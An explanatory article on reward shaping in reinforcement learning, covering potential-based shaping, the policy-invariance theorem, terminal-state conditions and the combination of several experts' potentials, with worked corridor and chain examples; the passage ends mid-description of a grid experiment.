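# Bayesian model combination of several experts' reward-shaping functions in reinforcement learning

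## What problem does combining several experts' shaping rewards solve?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. When rewards are rare, learning is slow, and a designer can try to speed it up by giving the agent extra reward during training for steps that look like progress. This practice, called reward shaping, needs an expert to judge what progress looks like, which could be a person, a rule of thumb or a program trained on a similar task. Often several experts are available, but they disagree and nobody knows which of them is right. *Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Experts* (Gimelfarb, Sanner and Lee, 2018) proposes that the agent take advice from all of them and learn during training how much weight to give each one. The method uses Bayesian model combination, a statistical technique for learning a good mixture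 of several models.

### Learning from reward

Murphy (2025) introduces the subject in *Reinforcement Learning* with a corridor of five cells, which is enough to show how such an agent learns. The cells are arranged in a column. The agent can move up or down among the three middle cells, called A, B and C from the top, and entering either end cell finishes the episode (one attempt at the task). Entering the bottom cell, the goal, gives a reward of 1, and every other step gives 0.

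The state is the cell the agent is in, and the actions are "up" and "down". A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, possibly at random with set probabilities. The task reward is the reward the agent gets at the goal. It defines the task, and the designer uses it to judge the agent.

Rewards that come later usually count for less. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, and the return is the discounted sum of task rewards from a given moment on. An agent that walks straight down from A receives 0, 0 and 1, so with γ = 0.9 its return from A is 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.81. If γ were 0, only the reward from the next step would count. With γ = 1, a delay would not reduce the return, so, as Murphy points out, an agent in the middle cell would have no reason to prefer down to up, since it could still reach the goal after a detour.

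The optimal value function, V*, gives the expected return from each state under the best policy. A Q-value is the expected return if the agent takes a particular action now and follows a given policy afterwards. Q* is the Q-value when that later policy is the best one. The values below are for the corridor with γ = 0.9, rounded to two places.

| Cell | V* | Q* for up | Q* for down |
|---|---|---|---|
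| A | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| C | 1.00 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

Going up from A has a value of 0 because the top cell ends the episode without a reward. An agent with this table could stop learning, since the best policy is to take the action with the larger Q* in each cell.

At the start, though, the agent has no such table, and it does not know where its actions lead or what they pay. It begins with rough estimates, say zero everywhere, and corrects one of them after each step by the temporal-difference update:

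Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ target − Q(s, a) ]

Here s is the state, a the action, and α the learning rate, which sets how far the estimate moves towards the target. The target is the reward the agent just received plus γ times the estimated value of what comes next. Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and SARSA, differ only in how they estimate that value. Q-learning uses the highest Q-value in the next state, whatever the agent does there, while SARSA uses the Q-value of the action the agent takes next. Suppose the agent moves from B to C, where its current Q-values are 0.5 for down and 0 for up, and then goes up. Q-learning's target for the move out of B is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and SARSA's is 0.

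A table of Q-values is practical for three cells. When a task has very many states, or continuous ones such as the angle of a pole balanced on a moving cart, deep Q-learning replaces the table with a neural network that takes a state as input and outputs a Q-value for each action. The learner commonly stores its past steps in a replay buffer as records like "in B, moved down, received 0, arrived in C", and trains on random batches of them. In one experiment, Gimelfarb and colleagues used a buffer of 10,000 records and batches of 16.

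The agent also has to try actions it does not yet rate highly to find out whether they are good. Under ε-greedy exploration, it picks a random action with probability ε and otherwise picks the action with the highest current estimate. Designers often shrink ε during training, so an agent in cell B might move up half the time at first and almost never later.

### Sparse rewards, and paying for progress

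Murphy calls a reward sparse when it is zero for almost all states and actions, and the corridor is a mild example. Until the agent first reaches the goal, every estimate is zero, so it can only move at random. A random walk that starts in A has a one in four chance of reaching the goal before the top exit. If the corridor had ninety-nine middle cells instead of three, the chance would be one in a hundred.

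The agent learns little from its first successes. Suppose α = 0.5 and the agent walks straight down from A. On the first trip, only the estimate for going down from C rises, to 0.5, because the steps out of A and B lead to cells whose estimates are still zero. On the second trip, the estimate for B becomes 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.225. The estimate for A first changes on the third trip, when it rises to about 0.10, still far below its true value of 0.81. Information about the goal travels back one cell per straight trip, so it would take ninety-nine such trips to reach the first cell of the long corridor.

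Even frequent rewards do not always show an agent whether it is making progress. *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Ibrahim, Mostafa and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a grid in which the agent receives +10 for reaching the goal and −1 for every other move. The agent receives a reward at each step, but the −1 is the same whether the step brought it nearer to the goal or took it further away.

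Reward shaping supplies the missing information. The designer adds to the task reward R a second reward F, the shaping reward, and trains the agent on the sum:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + F(s, a, s′)

where s′ is the state in which the agent arrives. The idea, as Ibrahim and colleagues note, comes from animal training, where a trainer rewards partial successes on the way to the full trick. The shaping reward belongs to training only. Nobody cares in the end how much of it the agent collected, and the designer still judges the finished policy by the task reward.

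A shaping reward causes trouble when the agent can earn it without doing the task. If the agent in the short corridor gets an extra 0.2 for every step down, the best policy is still to walk to the goal. If the bonus is 0.3, the agent does better by never finishing. From C, finishing gives it 1.3 and ends the episode, while stepping back up to B and down again for another 0.3, over and over, gives it a discounted total of about 1.42. The best policy changes at a bonus of a little under 0.27, a threshold that depends on γ and the size of the final reward. A designer would have trouble working out the equivalent threshold for a task that nobody has solved yet.

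In the best-known real case, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, used a version of SARSA to train an agent to keep a simulated bicycle upright and then ride it to a distant target. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the target but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, according to a passage from their paper quoted in Klassen (2016), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. On each lap, it earned rewards while heading towards the target and received no penalty while heading away. The learning algorithm had worked correctly, since circling earned plenty of reward under this scheme.

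Klassen simplifies the episode to a row of states in which each step gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives 100. Adding a bonus of 3 for every step towards the goal makes a step forward worth +2 and a step back −1, so an agent gains 1 each time it steps forward and back. Without discounting, repeating this enough times gives a higher total reward than any single trip to the goal. Murphy gives a football example, in which an agent that gets a bonus for touching the ball may learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win.

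The remedy in Klassen's example is to take back on the way back whatever the agent earned on the way forward. Give each state a number, 3 higher than the state before it, and let the shaping reward be the change in that number. A step forward still earns the bonus of 3, but a step back now costs 3 on top of the usual 1, and the round trip that used to earn 1 loses 2. The function Φ that assigns the numbers is a potential, and the general form of the shaping reward, with discounting, is

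F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that potential-based shaping leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, whatever the potential. They traced well-known failures of shaping to rewards that were not potential-based. A designer who uses potential-based shaping can therefore be wrong about the task without making it optimal for the agent to go in circles.

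### Several experts, some of them wrong

The theorem establishes which policy is best under the shaped rewards, but not how long the agent will take to find it, which depends a good deal on the quality of the potential. A natural choice of potential is an estimate of V*, which gives higher values to states with better prospects. In the corridor, a perfect expert would supply 0.81, 0.90 and 1.00 for A, B and C. Moving from B to C then earns a shaping reward of 0.9 × 1.00 − 0.90 = 0, while moving back earns 0.9 × 0.90 − 1.00 = −0.19. The agent is therefore penalized immediately for the wrong move, even if it has never seen the goal.

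A second expert might give the same numbers with every sign reversed. This expert rates C worst, and its potential gives the agent a shaping reward of 0.19 for going back up from C to B. The best policy is still the same, but the agent has to learn it while the shaping rewards keep encouraging the wrong moves.

Gimelfarb and colleagues consider a designer who has N potentials, Φ₁ to Φ_N, one from each expert. An expert can be anything that produces a potential, including a hand-written formula, a record of demonstrations or the value function from a related task already solved. Some of the potentials may be misleading, either through error or because the related task is less similar than it seemed. The agent does not know in advance which ones are misleading.

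A designer who must choose one of five experts, with no information about their quality, has a one in five chance of picking the best. Running a complete training with each expert would identify the best one, but it would require five training runs, even though shaping is meant to save time.

Another weakness of picking is that the best advice may not come from any one expert. Suppose one expert rates A, B and C at 0.71, 1.00 and 0.90, and another rates them at 0.91, 0.80 and 1.10. The first rates B above C and so penalizes the agent by 0.19 for the correct step from B to C. The second rates A above B and so penalizes the agent by 0.19 for the correct step from A to B. The averages of their ratings are 0.81, 0.90 and 1.00, which exactly match V*.

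Averaging the experts equally is sensible when their errors are independent and of similar size, but it gives a hopeless expert the same weight as a perfect one. Averaging a perfect expert with its negative makes the combined potential zero in every cell, so every shaping reward is also zero and the agent learns as slowly as it would with no advice. This example is extreme, but Gimelfarb and colleagues' experiments on a small grid include both the optimal value function and its negative among the five experts. In milder cases, one poor expert with values in the thousands will swamp several good ones with values in the tens, and adding more poor experts dilutes the good ones further.

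So the weights should depend on how good the experts are, and the agent has to find that out as it goes. It does have something to go on. If a potential is a guess at V*, it is also a forecast of the return, and training produces returns all the time. An agent that walks from B to the goal observes a return of 0.90. The perfect expert forecast 0.90 for that cell and its mirror image forecast −0.90, which is a reason to shift weight from the second to the first. The comparison needs no extra trips down the corridor, because the agent was going to make them anyway. (Early in training the agent plays badly and its returns can fall well short of V*, so the test is less clean than this example makes it look.)

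Gimelfarb and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm. The agent begins with a probability distribution over how much weight to give each of the N experts. After each training episode, it compares the experts' forecasts with the observed returns and updates the distribution using an approximate form of Bayes' theorem. It then averages the experts' potentials using the current expected weights and derives the next episode's shaping rewards from the combined potential. The computation per update grows linearly with the number of experts, and the procedure does not depend on a particular learning algorithm. The 2018 experiments pair it with Q-learning, SARSA and deep Q-learning on two tasks, navigating a grid and balancing a pole on a cart.

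## Why does potential-based shaping leave the optimal policy unchanged?

Potential-based shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged because the potentials of intermediate states cancel. The shaping rewards add a state's potential when the agent enters it and subtract it when the agent leaves, so over a whole episode only the potentials of the first and last states remain. The agent cannot change where it started, and the designer can set the last state's potential to zero.

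### The theorem and the telescoping sum

The theorem concerns a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement-learning task. Besides the states, actions, discount factor and task reward, it includes a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state s′ once the agent has taken action a in state s. Shaping changes only the reward, from R to R + F. Ng, Harada and Russell proved a claim in each direction:

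- Sufficiency: if F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for some potential Φ, every policy that is optimal with the reward R + F is also optimal with R, and vice versa.
- Necessity: if no such Φ exists, there are a transition function and a task reward R for which no policy that is optimal with R + F is optimal with R.

The wording of the necessity claim follows a restatement in *Robusta* (2021), a paper that applies reinforcement learning to feature selection.

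To prove sufficiency, take an agent that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T. Its discounted shaping rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains +γΦ(s₁), and the second, once multiplied out, contains −γΦ(s₁). The same thing happens at every later join. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum, and it collapses to

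γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Suppose for now that the term γ^T Φ(s_T) is zero. The agent then collects −Φ(s₀) in shaping rewards on every possible trajectory from s₀, so it makes no difference whether chance plays a part along the way. If Q′ stands for the Q-values of the shaped task,

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s).

The amount subtracted depends on the state but not on the action, so all the Q-values in a given state change by the same amount and the best action stays the same.

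### A chain with bad advice

In a simple example, an agent starts in state A, can move to state B, and from B can reach the goal, which ends the episode with a reward of 10. It can also wait in A or go back from B to A. The discount factor is 0.9. An expert supplies the potentials Φ(A) = 5, Φ(B) = −4 and Φ(goal) = 0. This is bad advice, because B has a lower potential than A even though it is nearer the goal.

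| Move | Task reward | Shaping reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wait in A | 0 | 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5 |
| A to B | 0 | 0.9 × (−4) − 5 = −8.6 |
| B back to A | 0 | 0.9 × 5 + 4 = 8.5 |
| B to goal | 10 | 0.9 × 0 + 4 = 4 |

The agent loses 8.6 for the correct first move and gains 8.5 for undoing it. Over a whole journey, though, the discounted shaping rewards add up to the same total. On the direct path, the agent collects −8.6 and then 4, which is discounted to 3.6, for a total of −5. If it first waits one step in A, it collects −0.5, then −7.74 and 3.24 after discounting, which also total −5. If it waits in A forever, it collects −0.5 − 0.45 − 0.405 − …, which again sums to −5.

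The task rewards still favor the direct path, which has a return of 9, compared with 8.1 after one step of waiting. Adding the expert's shaping rewards changes these returns to 4 and 3.1, so the difference remains 0.9. Shaping also leaves the differences between actions' Q-values under the best policy unchanged in each state.

| State and action | Q* for the task | Q* with shaping |
|---|---|---|
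| A, wait | 8.1 | 3.1 |
| A, forward | 9 | 4 |
| B, back | 8.1 | 12.1 |
| B, forward | 10 | 14 |

Both values for A have fallen by 5 and both values for B have risen by 4.

A loop can still bring in some shaping reward. An agent that goes from B back to A and then to B again collects 8.5 − 7.74 = 0.76. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, corrects the common claim that a cycle generates no shaping reward, and points out that the theorem rules out a gain from looping when the whole trajectory is counted. Here the loop delays the 4 that the agent collects for moving from B to the goal by two steps, which reduces it to 3.24, a loss of exactly 0.76. No such loss offset the bonus for riding a bicycle towards its target.

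Klassen gives a different proof, which works one step at a time. Optimal Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation, in which Q*(s, a) is the expected value of R(s, a, s′) plus γ times the largest Q* in s′. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, then adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) on the right, gives the Bellman equation of the shaped task, with Q* − Φ in place of Q*. With discounting, the equation has only one solution, so Q* − Φ are the optimal Q-values of the shaped task.

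The shift by −Φ(s) applies to every policy, and Klassen concludes that shaping preserves near-optimal policies too. A policy that falls 0.1 short of the best under the shaped rewards also falls 0.1 short under the task reward, which is useful because training often stops before it has found the exact optimum. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that potential-based shaping adds a constant to the return of every trajectory from a given state, and that adding such a constant amounts to potential-based shaping, with a potential in that state of minus the constant.

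### What the necessity claim rules out

Potential-based functions are the only shaping rewards guaranteed to preserve optimal policies in every environment. Any other form of shaping reward changes the best policy in at least one environment, though it may leave it unchanged in a particular one. Gimelfarb and colleagues use a common shorthand for this result when they describe potential-based functions as the only class of shaping rewards that preserves optimal policies.

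For example, no potential generates the flat bonus of 0.2 for each step down the corridor, yet the bonus is harmless when the goal reward is 1. It is harmful when the goal reward is 0.5, because finishing from the cell next to the goal then gives the agent 0.7, while stepping back and forth forever gives it about 0.95.

A similar environment exists for every other shaping reward that lacks a potential. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, call a reward function conservative if its discounted total is the same on any two endless trajectories from the same state. The name comes from physics, where the energy needed to move an object against a conservative force such as gravity depends only on the start and end points. They prove that a reward function is conservative exactly when it comes from a bounded potential. So without such a potential, some two trajectories from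 the same state have different totals.

Suppose the left route brings 0.3 more shaping reward than the right one. In an environment where the agent's only choice is between these routes and the right one brings 0.1 more task reward, the right route is better, but an agent trained on the sum of task and shaping reward prefers the left by 0.2.

Leaving the discount factor out of the formula can change the optimal policy. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, notes that the terms of Φ(s′) − Φ(s) no longer cancel in a discounted task. Suppose the expert in the chain rates A at 50 instead of 5. Without the discount factor, an agent in B receives 54 for going back to A and can then wait there with no penalty, whereas finishing brings it only 10 + 4 = 14. With the discount factor, going back brings 49, but the agent then loses 5 for each step it waits. Discounted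 back to B, the losses from waiting forever add up to 45. Going back is therefore worth only 4 in total, so the agent does better to finish, which still brings 14.

Jenner and colleagues consider a designer who knows in advance that certain moves are impossible, as in a two-by-two grid where the agent can never move diagonally, or upwards on the right-hand side. Even with this partial knowledge, potential-based shaping is the only additive form that is safe in every environment consistent with it, provided that whenever a state has two possible next states, the agent could have a separate action for each.

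A designer who knows the full transition function can change the reward in more ways without changing the optimal policy. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines this wider set of changes. The designer can pick any new value for each state and then adjust the rewards to fit, as long as the best actions stay the best. In the chain, a penalty of 1 for waiting in A and for going back from B would qualify, although no potential generates it. But to choose this penalty, the designer must already know which actions are wrong, and so has already solved the task.

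Some methods try to find suitable corrections during training. Bahrpeyma describes one by Forbes and colleagues (2025) that adjusts an exploration bonus at each step, using the agent's current value estimates, so that the best actions remain best. The guarantee assumes that training settles on a stable policy. Potential-based shaping does not need this assumption because its theorem compares two tasks and does not involve a learner.

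### How the task ends

The proof set aside the term γ^T Φ(s_T), the discounted potential of the last state. In a task that never ends, this term shrinks to zero if the potential is bounded, meaning that its values stay within fixed limits. Any potential over a finite set of states is bounded, so the condition matters only when there are infinitely many states.

Potential-based shaping can change the optimal policy in an endless row of states numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, and at each step the agent can stay put for a task reward of 0.05 or move one state to the right for no reward. Staying forever is best, with a return of 0.5. Now let the potential be 1 in state 0 and grow by a factor of 1/0.9 from each state to the next. The shaping reward for moving right is zero because the growth offsets the discount, while the shaping reward for staying in state 0 is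 −0.1 per step, or −1 in total. With shaping, staying in state 0 is worth −0.5 and moving right forever is worth 0, so the agent does best by never collecting any task reward.

Designers sometimes judge performance on a never-ending task by the average reward per step, without discounting. Dai (2022), in *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes*, shows that the telescoping argument still applies. The shaping rewards add up to a difference between two potentials, and their average per step approaches zero as the number of steps grows.

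When episodes can end, the potential of a terminal state must also be zero. Suppose the expert in the chain sets Φ(goal) = −20, keeping Φ(A) = 5 and Φ(B) = −4. The shaping reward for the last move is now 0.9 × (−20) + 4 = −14, so the agent receives −4 instead of 14 for reaching the goal. The direct path from A is worth −8.6 − 3.6 = −12.2, while waiting in A forever is still worth −5, so the best policy is now never to reach the goal.

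With several terminal states, nonzero terminal potentials can also make the agent prefer the wrong one. Grześ gives an example in which one goal has a task reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and another has a task reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The state before them has a potential of 0. At γ = 0.9, the agent receives 900 for entering the first goal and 109 for entering the second. It prefers the first goal for any γ above 10/99, or about 0.1. Setting both terminal potentials to zero leaves rewards of 0 and 100, so the agent prefers the second.

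Grześ also finds that a shared non-zero potential is harmless when there is no discounting and every episode ends at a goal, because it adds the same constant to every episode. With discounting, the constant counts for more in a short episode than in a long one, so it can change the optimal policy even when there is only one goal, as in the chain.

The proof for endless tasks does not need this rule. Jenner and colleagues treat a terminal state as one where the agent keeps taking steps but never leaves. With Φ(goal) = −20, each of those steps gives a shaping reward of 0.9 × (−20) + 20 = 2. With discounting, an endless series of these rewards adds up to 20, which cancels the −20. In practice, training episodes end at the goal, so the agent never collects these rewards. If the terminal potential is zero, the rewards are also zero, and the agent loses nothing by stopping.

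Grześ had previously proposed a different fix, leaving out the shaping reward on the final move. This does not work because the sum then ends one state earlier, and that state's potential causes the same problem.

Recent papers do not always state the condition that terminal states must have zero potential. Yang (2026), in *PhysEDA*, trains a program to place capacitors on a chip and argues that any potential leaves the optimal policy unchanged, because the shaping rewards depend only on the endpoints. But the agent chooses the final endpoint, which is the finished layout, so the argument holds only if every finished layout has a potential of zero. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, state the condition and build it into their method. They learn a potential from an AI model's judgements about which of two images is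 closer to the goal, and set it to zero in terminal states. Wrong judgements then do not change which policy is best, so they can use a small, cheap model despite its mistakes.

Time limits need similar care. If an episode stops after a fixed number of steps, the sum ends at whatever state the agent has reached, and Grześ requires the potential of that state to be zero on that occasion. It can keep its usual value whenever the agent is only passing through. Suppose again that Φ(A) = 50, and that each episode in the chain stops after two steps. Without the correction, walking to the goal is worth 9 − 50 = −41, while waiting in A for both steps is worth 0.81 × 50 − 50 = −9.5. With the correction, waiting is worth −50 and walking to the goal is better by 9, as it should be. (Some learners treat a time limit as an interruption and go on counting the estimated value of the state where they stopped.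 For them the episode has not really ended, and the usual potential is the right one.)

Gimelfarb and colleagues' grid experiments use episodes of 200 steps without discounting, so a non-zero potential in the last state would count in full toward the return. Their pseudocode applies the shaping formula throughout and never sets the final potential to zero, so an implementation would need to add that step.

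### Several potentials at once

The theorem covers one potential, but extending it to several experts takes only a line of algebra. Give each expert i a fixed weight wᵢ and add up the weighted shaping rewards:

Σ wᵢ[γΦᵢ(s′) − Φᵢ(s)] = γ Σ wᵢΦᵢ(s′) − Σ wᵢΦᵢ(s).

The right-hand side is the shaping reward for the single potential Σ wᵢΦᵢ. A fixed weighted sum of potentials is therefore a potential, so any fixed weighting of the experts leaves the optimal policy unchanged, even one that puts all the weight on the worst expert. The weights need not be positive or add up to one. If every expert's potential is bounded and zero in terminal states, so is the sum for any finite number of experts.

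In the chain, a perfect expert would supply the optimal values, 9 for A and 10 for B. If this expert has a weight of 0.75 and the bad expert, which supplies 5 for A and −4 for B, has a weight of 0.25, the combined potential is 8 for A and 6.5 for B. The shaping reward is then −2.15 for moving from A to B and −6.5 for moving from B to the goal. After the second reward is discounted, the total from A is −2.15 − 5.85 = −8, which is the negative of A's combined potential.

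A designer might also want to trust different experts in different states. This leaves the optimal policy unchanged if the designer combines the potentials before computing the shaping reward, because the combined potential is still one number per state. Switching between the experts' shaping rewards, however, can change the optimal policy. Suppose the designer uses the bad expert's shaping rewards for moves out of A and the perfect expert's for moves out of B. The agent then receives shaping rewards of −8.6 for moving to B and −10 for reaching the goal. Including the task reward, the direct path has a return of −8.6 and waiting in A forever has a return of −5, so the best policy is to wait. If the designer instead combines the potentials first, the combined potential is 5 for A and 10 for B, and shaping adds −5 to the return of either course.

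Gimelfarb and colleagues' algorithm combines the experts' potentials first and keeps the weights fixed during each episode, so the telescoping sum applies within an episode. The weights, and therefore the combined potential, change between episodes, and the theorem for a fixed potential does not cover this change.

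## Why can shaping speed up learning, and when does it slow it down?

Shaping can speed up learning because it gives the agent immediate feedback on moves whose consequences would otherwise appear only at the end of the task. It slows learning when that feedback favors wrong moves or is out of scale with the agent's initial estimates. One cannot tell from the invariance theorem which will happen.

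The best potential is V*, which Ng, Harada and Russell suggested as a natural choice. In the chain from the previous section, V* is 9 in A and 10 in B.

| Move | Task reward | Shaping reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait in A | 0 | 0.9 × 9 − 9 = −0.9 | −0.9 |
| A to B | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0 | 0 |
| B back to A | 0 | 0.9 × 9 − 10 = −1.9 | −1.9 |
| B to goal | 10 | 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 | 0 |

Every correct move earns a total of 0, and every wrong move brings an immediate penalty equal to the difference between its value and the best move's. Waiting in A is worth 8.1 and moving on is worth 9, so waiting earns −0.9. An agent that maximized only the next reward would still choose correctly in both states.

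Shaping saves more time on longer tasks. Without it, the agent needs ninety-nine straight trips before the goal affects its estimates for the first cell of the long corridor. With V* as the potential and all estimates starting at zero, the agent makes at most one mistake per cell, apart from its random exploration, because trying up makes the estimate for up negative while the estimate for down stays at zero.

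### Shaping as a set of starting estimates

Nobody knows V* in advance, so in practice we need to know how an imperfect potential affects learning. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) proved that it has the same effect as changing the initial Q-values. The proof compares two Q-learning agents, one that receives the shaping reward and one that receives only the task reward but whose initial Q-values in each state s are higher by Φ(s). If both agents have the same experiences, every update changes their Q-values by the same amount.

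To see why, let Q stand for the shaped agent's current estimates and suppose that the other agent's are Q + Φ. After a step from s to s′ with task reward r, the shaped agent's error (its target minus its current estimate) is

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a).

The unshaped agent's error is

r + γ max [Q(s′, ·) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)].

Since Φ(s′) is the same for every action, it comes out of the maximum, and the two errors are equal. The tables still differ by Φ after the update, so the argument applies again at the next step. In the chain with V* as the potential and α = 0.5, a shaped agent that waits in A lowers its estimate for waiting from 0 to −0.45, while an unshaped agent that starts at 9 lowers it to 8.55.

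Equal updates produce equal behavior if the agent chooses actions only by the differences between Q-values in a state. ε-greedy exploration does this, and so does softmax exploration, which picks actions at random but favors those with higher Q-values. A rule that picked actions in proportion to their Q-values would depend on more than the differences. With values of 9 and 8.1, it would choose the better action 53% of the time, but subtracting 5 from both would raise this to 56%.

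Wiewiora extends the result to SARSA and related methods, and concludes that a designer whose agent uses a table should add the potential to the table's initial values instead of changing the rewards. This isn't really practical in deep learning, because a neural network has no table entries to set. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, give this difficulty as a reason for expressing prior knowledge as a reward. They also explain that rewarding closeness to a goal helps by correcting initial estimates that are too low for states near the goal.

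*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions for the equivalence unrealistically strict. That criticism is fair for neural networks, but a tabular agent with ε-greedy exploration meets the conditions. The equivalence also requires the potential to stay fixed during training, and the potential changes when an agent keeps reweighting its experts.

The bad expert in the previous section rated A at 5 and B at −4. By the equivalence, an agent that uses this expert's potential learns as if its estimates had started at those values. Suppose α = 0.5 and the agent first moves from A to B. Its estimate for that move drops from 5 to 0.7. If it then goes back to A, its estimate for going back rises from −4 to 0.25, while its estimate for the untried move to the goal is still −4.

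Without random exploration, the agent waits in A for 39 steps, until the estimate for waiting has fallen below 0.7. It then returns to B and goes back again, because 0.25 is more than −4. It never reaches the goal. With random exploration, the agent escapes this loop once it happens to step forward from B, but in a longer task it may need many lucky steps in a row. Wiewiora warns that when the starting values are too low, the time to find a goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. If the starting values are too high and the environment is deterministic, the time grows only polynomially, since the agent moves on to an untried action whenever one turns out worse than estimated. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) also warns that a bad potential can slow learning by any amount.

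### Adding a constant to the potential

Even a perfect potential can fail if the agent's initial Q-values are poorly chosen. Müller and Kudenko (2025) showed this in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, using V* as the potential on a 25-by-25 grid. When all Q-values started at −1 or at 1, the agent had not learned the task after 100,000 steps. When they started at 0, it learned quickly, although its performance took longer to settle.

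Shaping can speed up or slow down learning through its effect on the first update. If every estimate starts at the same value q, the target for the first step is the total reward, including the shaping reward, plus γq. The estimate therefore rises only if the total reward is greater than (1 − γ)q. Ideally, this happens for all good actions and no bad ones.

Suppose an agent in the chain uses V* as its potential but its estimates start at −20. The threshold is 0.1 × (−20) = −2. Waiting in A gives a reward of −0.9, which is above the threshold, so the estimate for waiting rises and a greedy agent waits again. That estimate climbs towards −9 while the estimate for the untried move to B stays at −20, so the agent never leaves A. If the estimates start at +20 instead, each move's estimate falls when the agent tries it. The agent then has to try every move, which takes time but does not trap it.

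Changing the starting estimates would solve the problem, but this is awkward with a neural network. Müller and Kudenko add a constant c to the potential of every non-terminal state instead. The expert's ranking of those states stays the same, and every shaping reward between them changes by (γ − 1)c. Their rule for choosing the constant can be written as

c = r/(1 − γ) − q,

where r is the task reward for an ordinary step. In the example, r = 0 and q = −20, so c = 20 and the potentials become 29 and 30. Moving from A to B now earns −2, exactly the threshold, and waiting earns −2.9. The agent behaves as if its estimates had started at 0.

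Müller and Kudenko tested constants with deep Q-learning on two standard tasks, with ten training runs for each setting. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, and each step gives a reward of −1. With the car's speed as the potential, the agent learned to solve the task reliably only when the constant added 0 or 1 to the shaping reward at each step. It did best with 1, which cancels the −1. In Cart Pole, where each step earns 1 until the pole falls, constants that raised the shaping reward kept performance close to zero. Shaped agents learned faster than unshaped ones when the constant lowered the shaping reward or when there was no constant.

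Because terminal states must keep a potential of zero, adding the constant c changes the shaping reward on the last step by −c, which can be far more than the change on any other step. In a grid where each step had a reward of −1, the rule gave large negative potentials, so ending an episode in any way brought a large positive shaping reward. Some agents kept returning to the spot where a time limit had cut off an earlier episode. Runs with the recommended constant either succeeded very quickly or did not succeed within the training budget.

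### How much time good advice can save

Laud and DeJong (2003), in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, measure a task's difficulty by its reward horizon. This is the number of steps of reward an agent must consider to identify the best first action from any state that the best policy visits. The best action must also stand out enough from random variation for the agent to detect it in a reasonable number of trials. In the long corridor, the horizon is 99 without shaping and 1 with V* as the potential.

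Laud and DeJong give an algorithm that exploits a short horizon. From each state it has not yet settled, it tries out every policy of that length and keeps the first action of the best. The number of episodes it needs grows exponentially with the horizon, but it does not depend on the total number of states, only on how many of them matter to a good policy. With two actions and no randomness, there are 2 action sequences of length 1 and about 6 × 10²⁹ of length 99. (The larger number reflects how exhaustive this algorithm is more than how hard the task is, since even a random walk sometimes reaches the goal.)

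They also varied the delay of a shaping reward for a simulated two-legged walker trained with ordinary Q-learning, in episodes of about 30 actions. The walker first averaged 11 metres after 1,400 episodes when it received the shaping reward after every action, 2,700 when it received the average reward every 5 actions, 4,500 when it received the average every 15 actions, and 7,000 with no shaping reward. The advice was the same in all three shaped conditions, so most of the benefit came from receiving it promptly.

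Shaping can also save time by ruling out parts of the task. In *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) study an agent that has a rough estimate of V* and knows a factor β such that β times the estimate is never below V*. This gives the agent an upper bound on the value of any state. Suppose the main route is worth 9 and the estimate for a side passage is 2. If β is 1.5, the passage is worth at most 3, so the agent can soon ignore it and everything beyond it. If β is 6, the bound is 12, and the agent has to explore the passage.

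Gupta and colleagues prove a bound on regret, the total return the agent loses during training by not acting optimally. The main term of the bound depends on the number of states that the agent cannot rule out using the estimate, which may be far smaller than the total number of states. In their simulations, the advice helped most in a corridor where the agent started in the middle and half of the states were irrelevant. It helped less in a single winding corridor, where the agent had no other route to take.

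Their algorithm uses the estimate to cap the agent's values and to scale a bonus for trying rarely visited actions, but it does not use potential-based shaping. The bound therefore shows how much an approximate V* can help a learner designed to exploit it, and it does not apply to an agent that only adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to its rewards.

### A controlled test with two kinds of distance

*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) compares good and poor potentials while keeping everything else the same. It uses two navigation tasks on a 9-by-9 grid, with the start near one corner and the goal near the opposite one. In SimpleCrossing, a wall with a single opening lies across the grid. In LavaCrossing, a line of lava with a single opening replaces the wall, and stepping into the lava ends the episode with no reward. The layout changes every episode. Reaching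 the goal earns a reward between 0.1 and 1, depending on speed, and the time limit is 324 steps.

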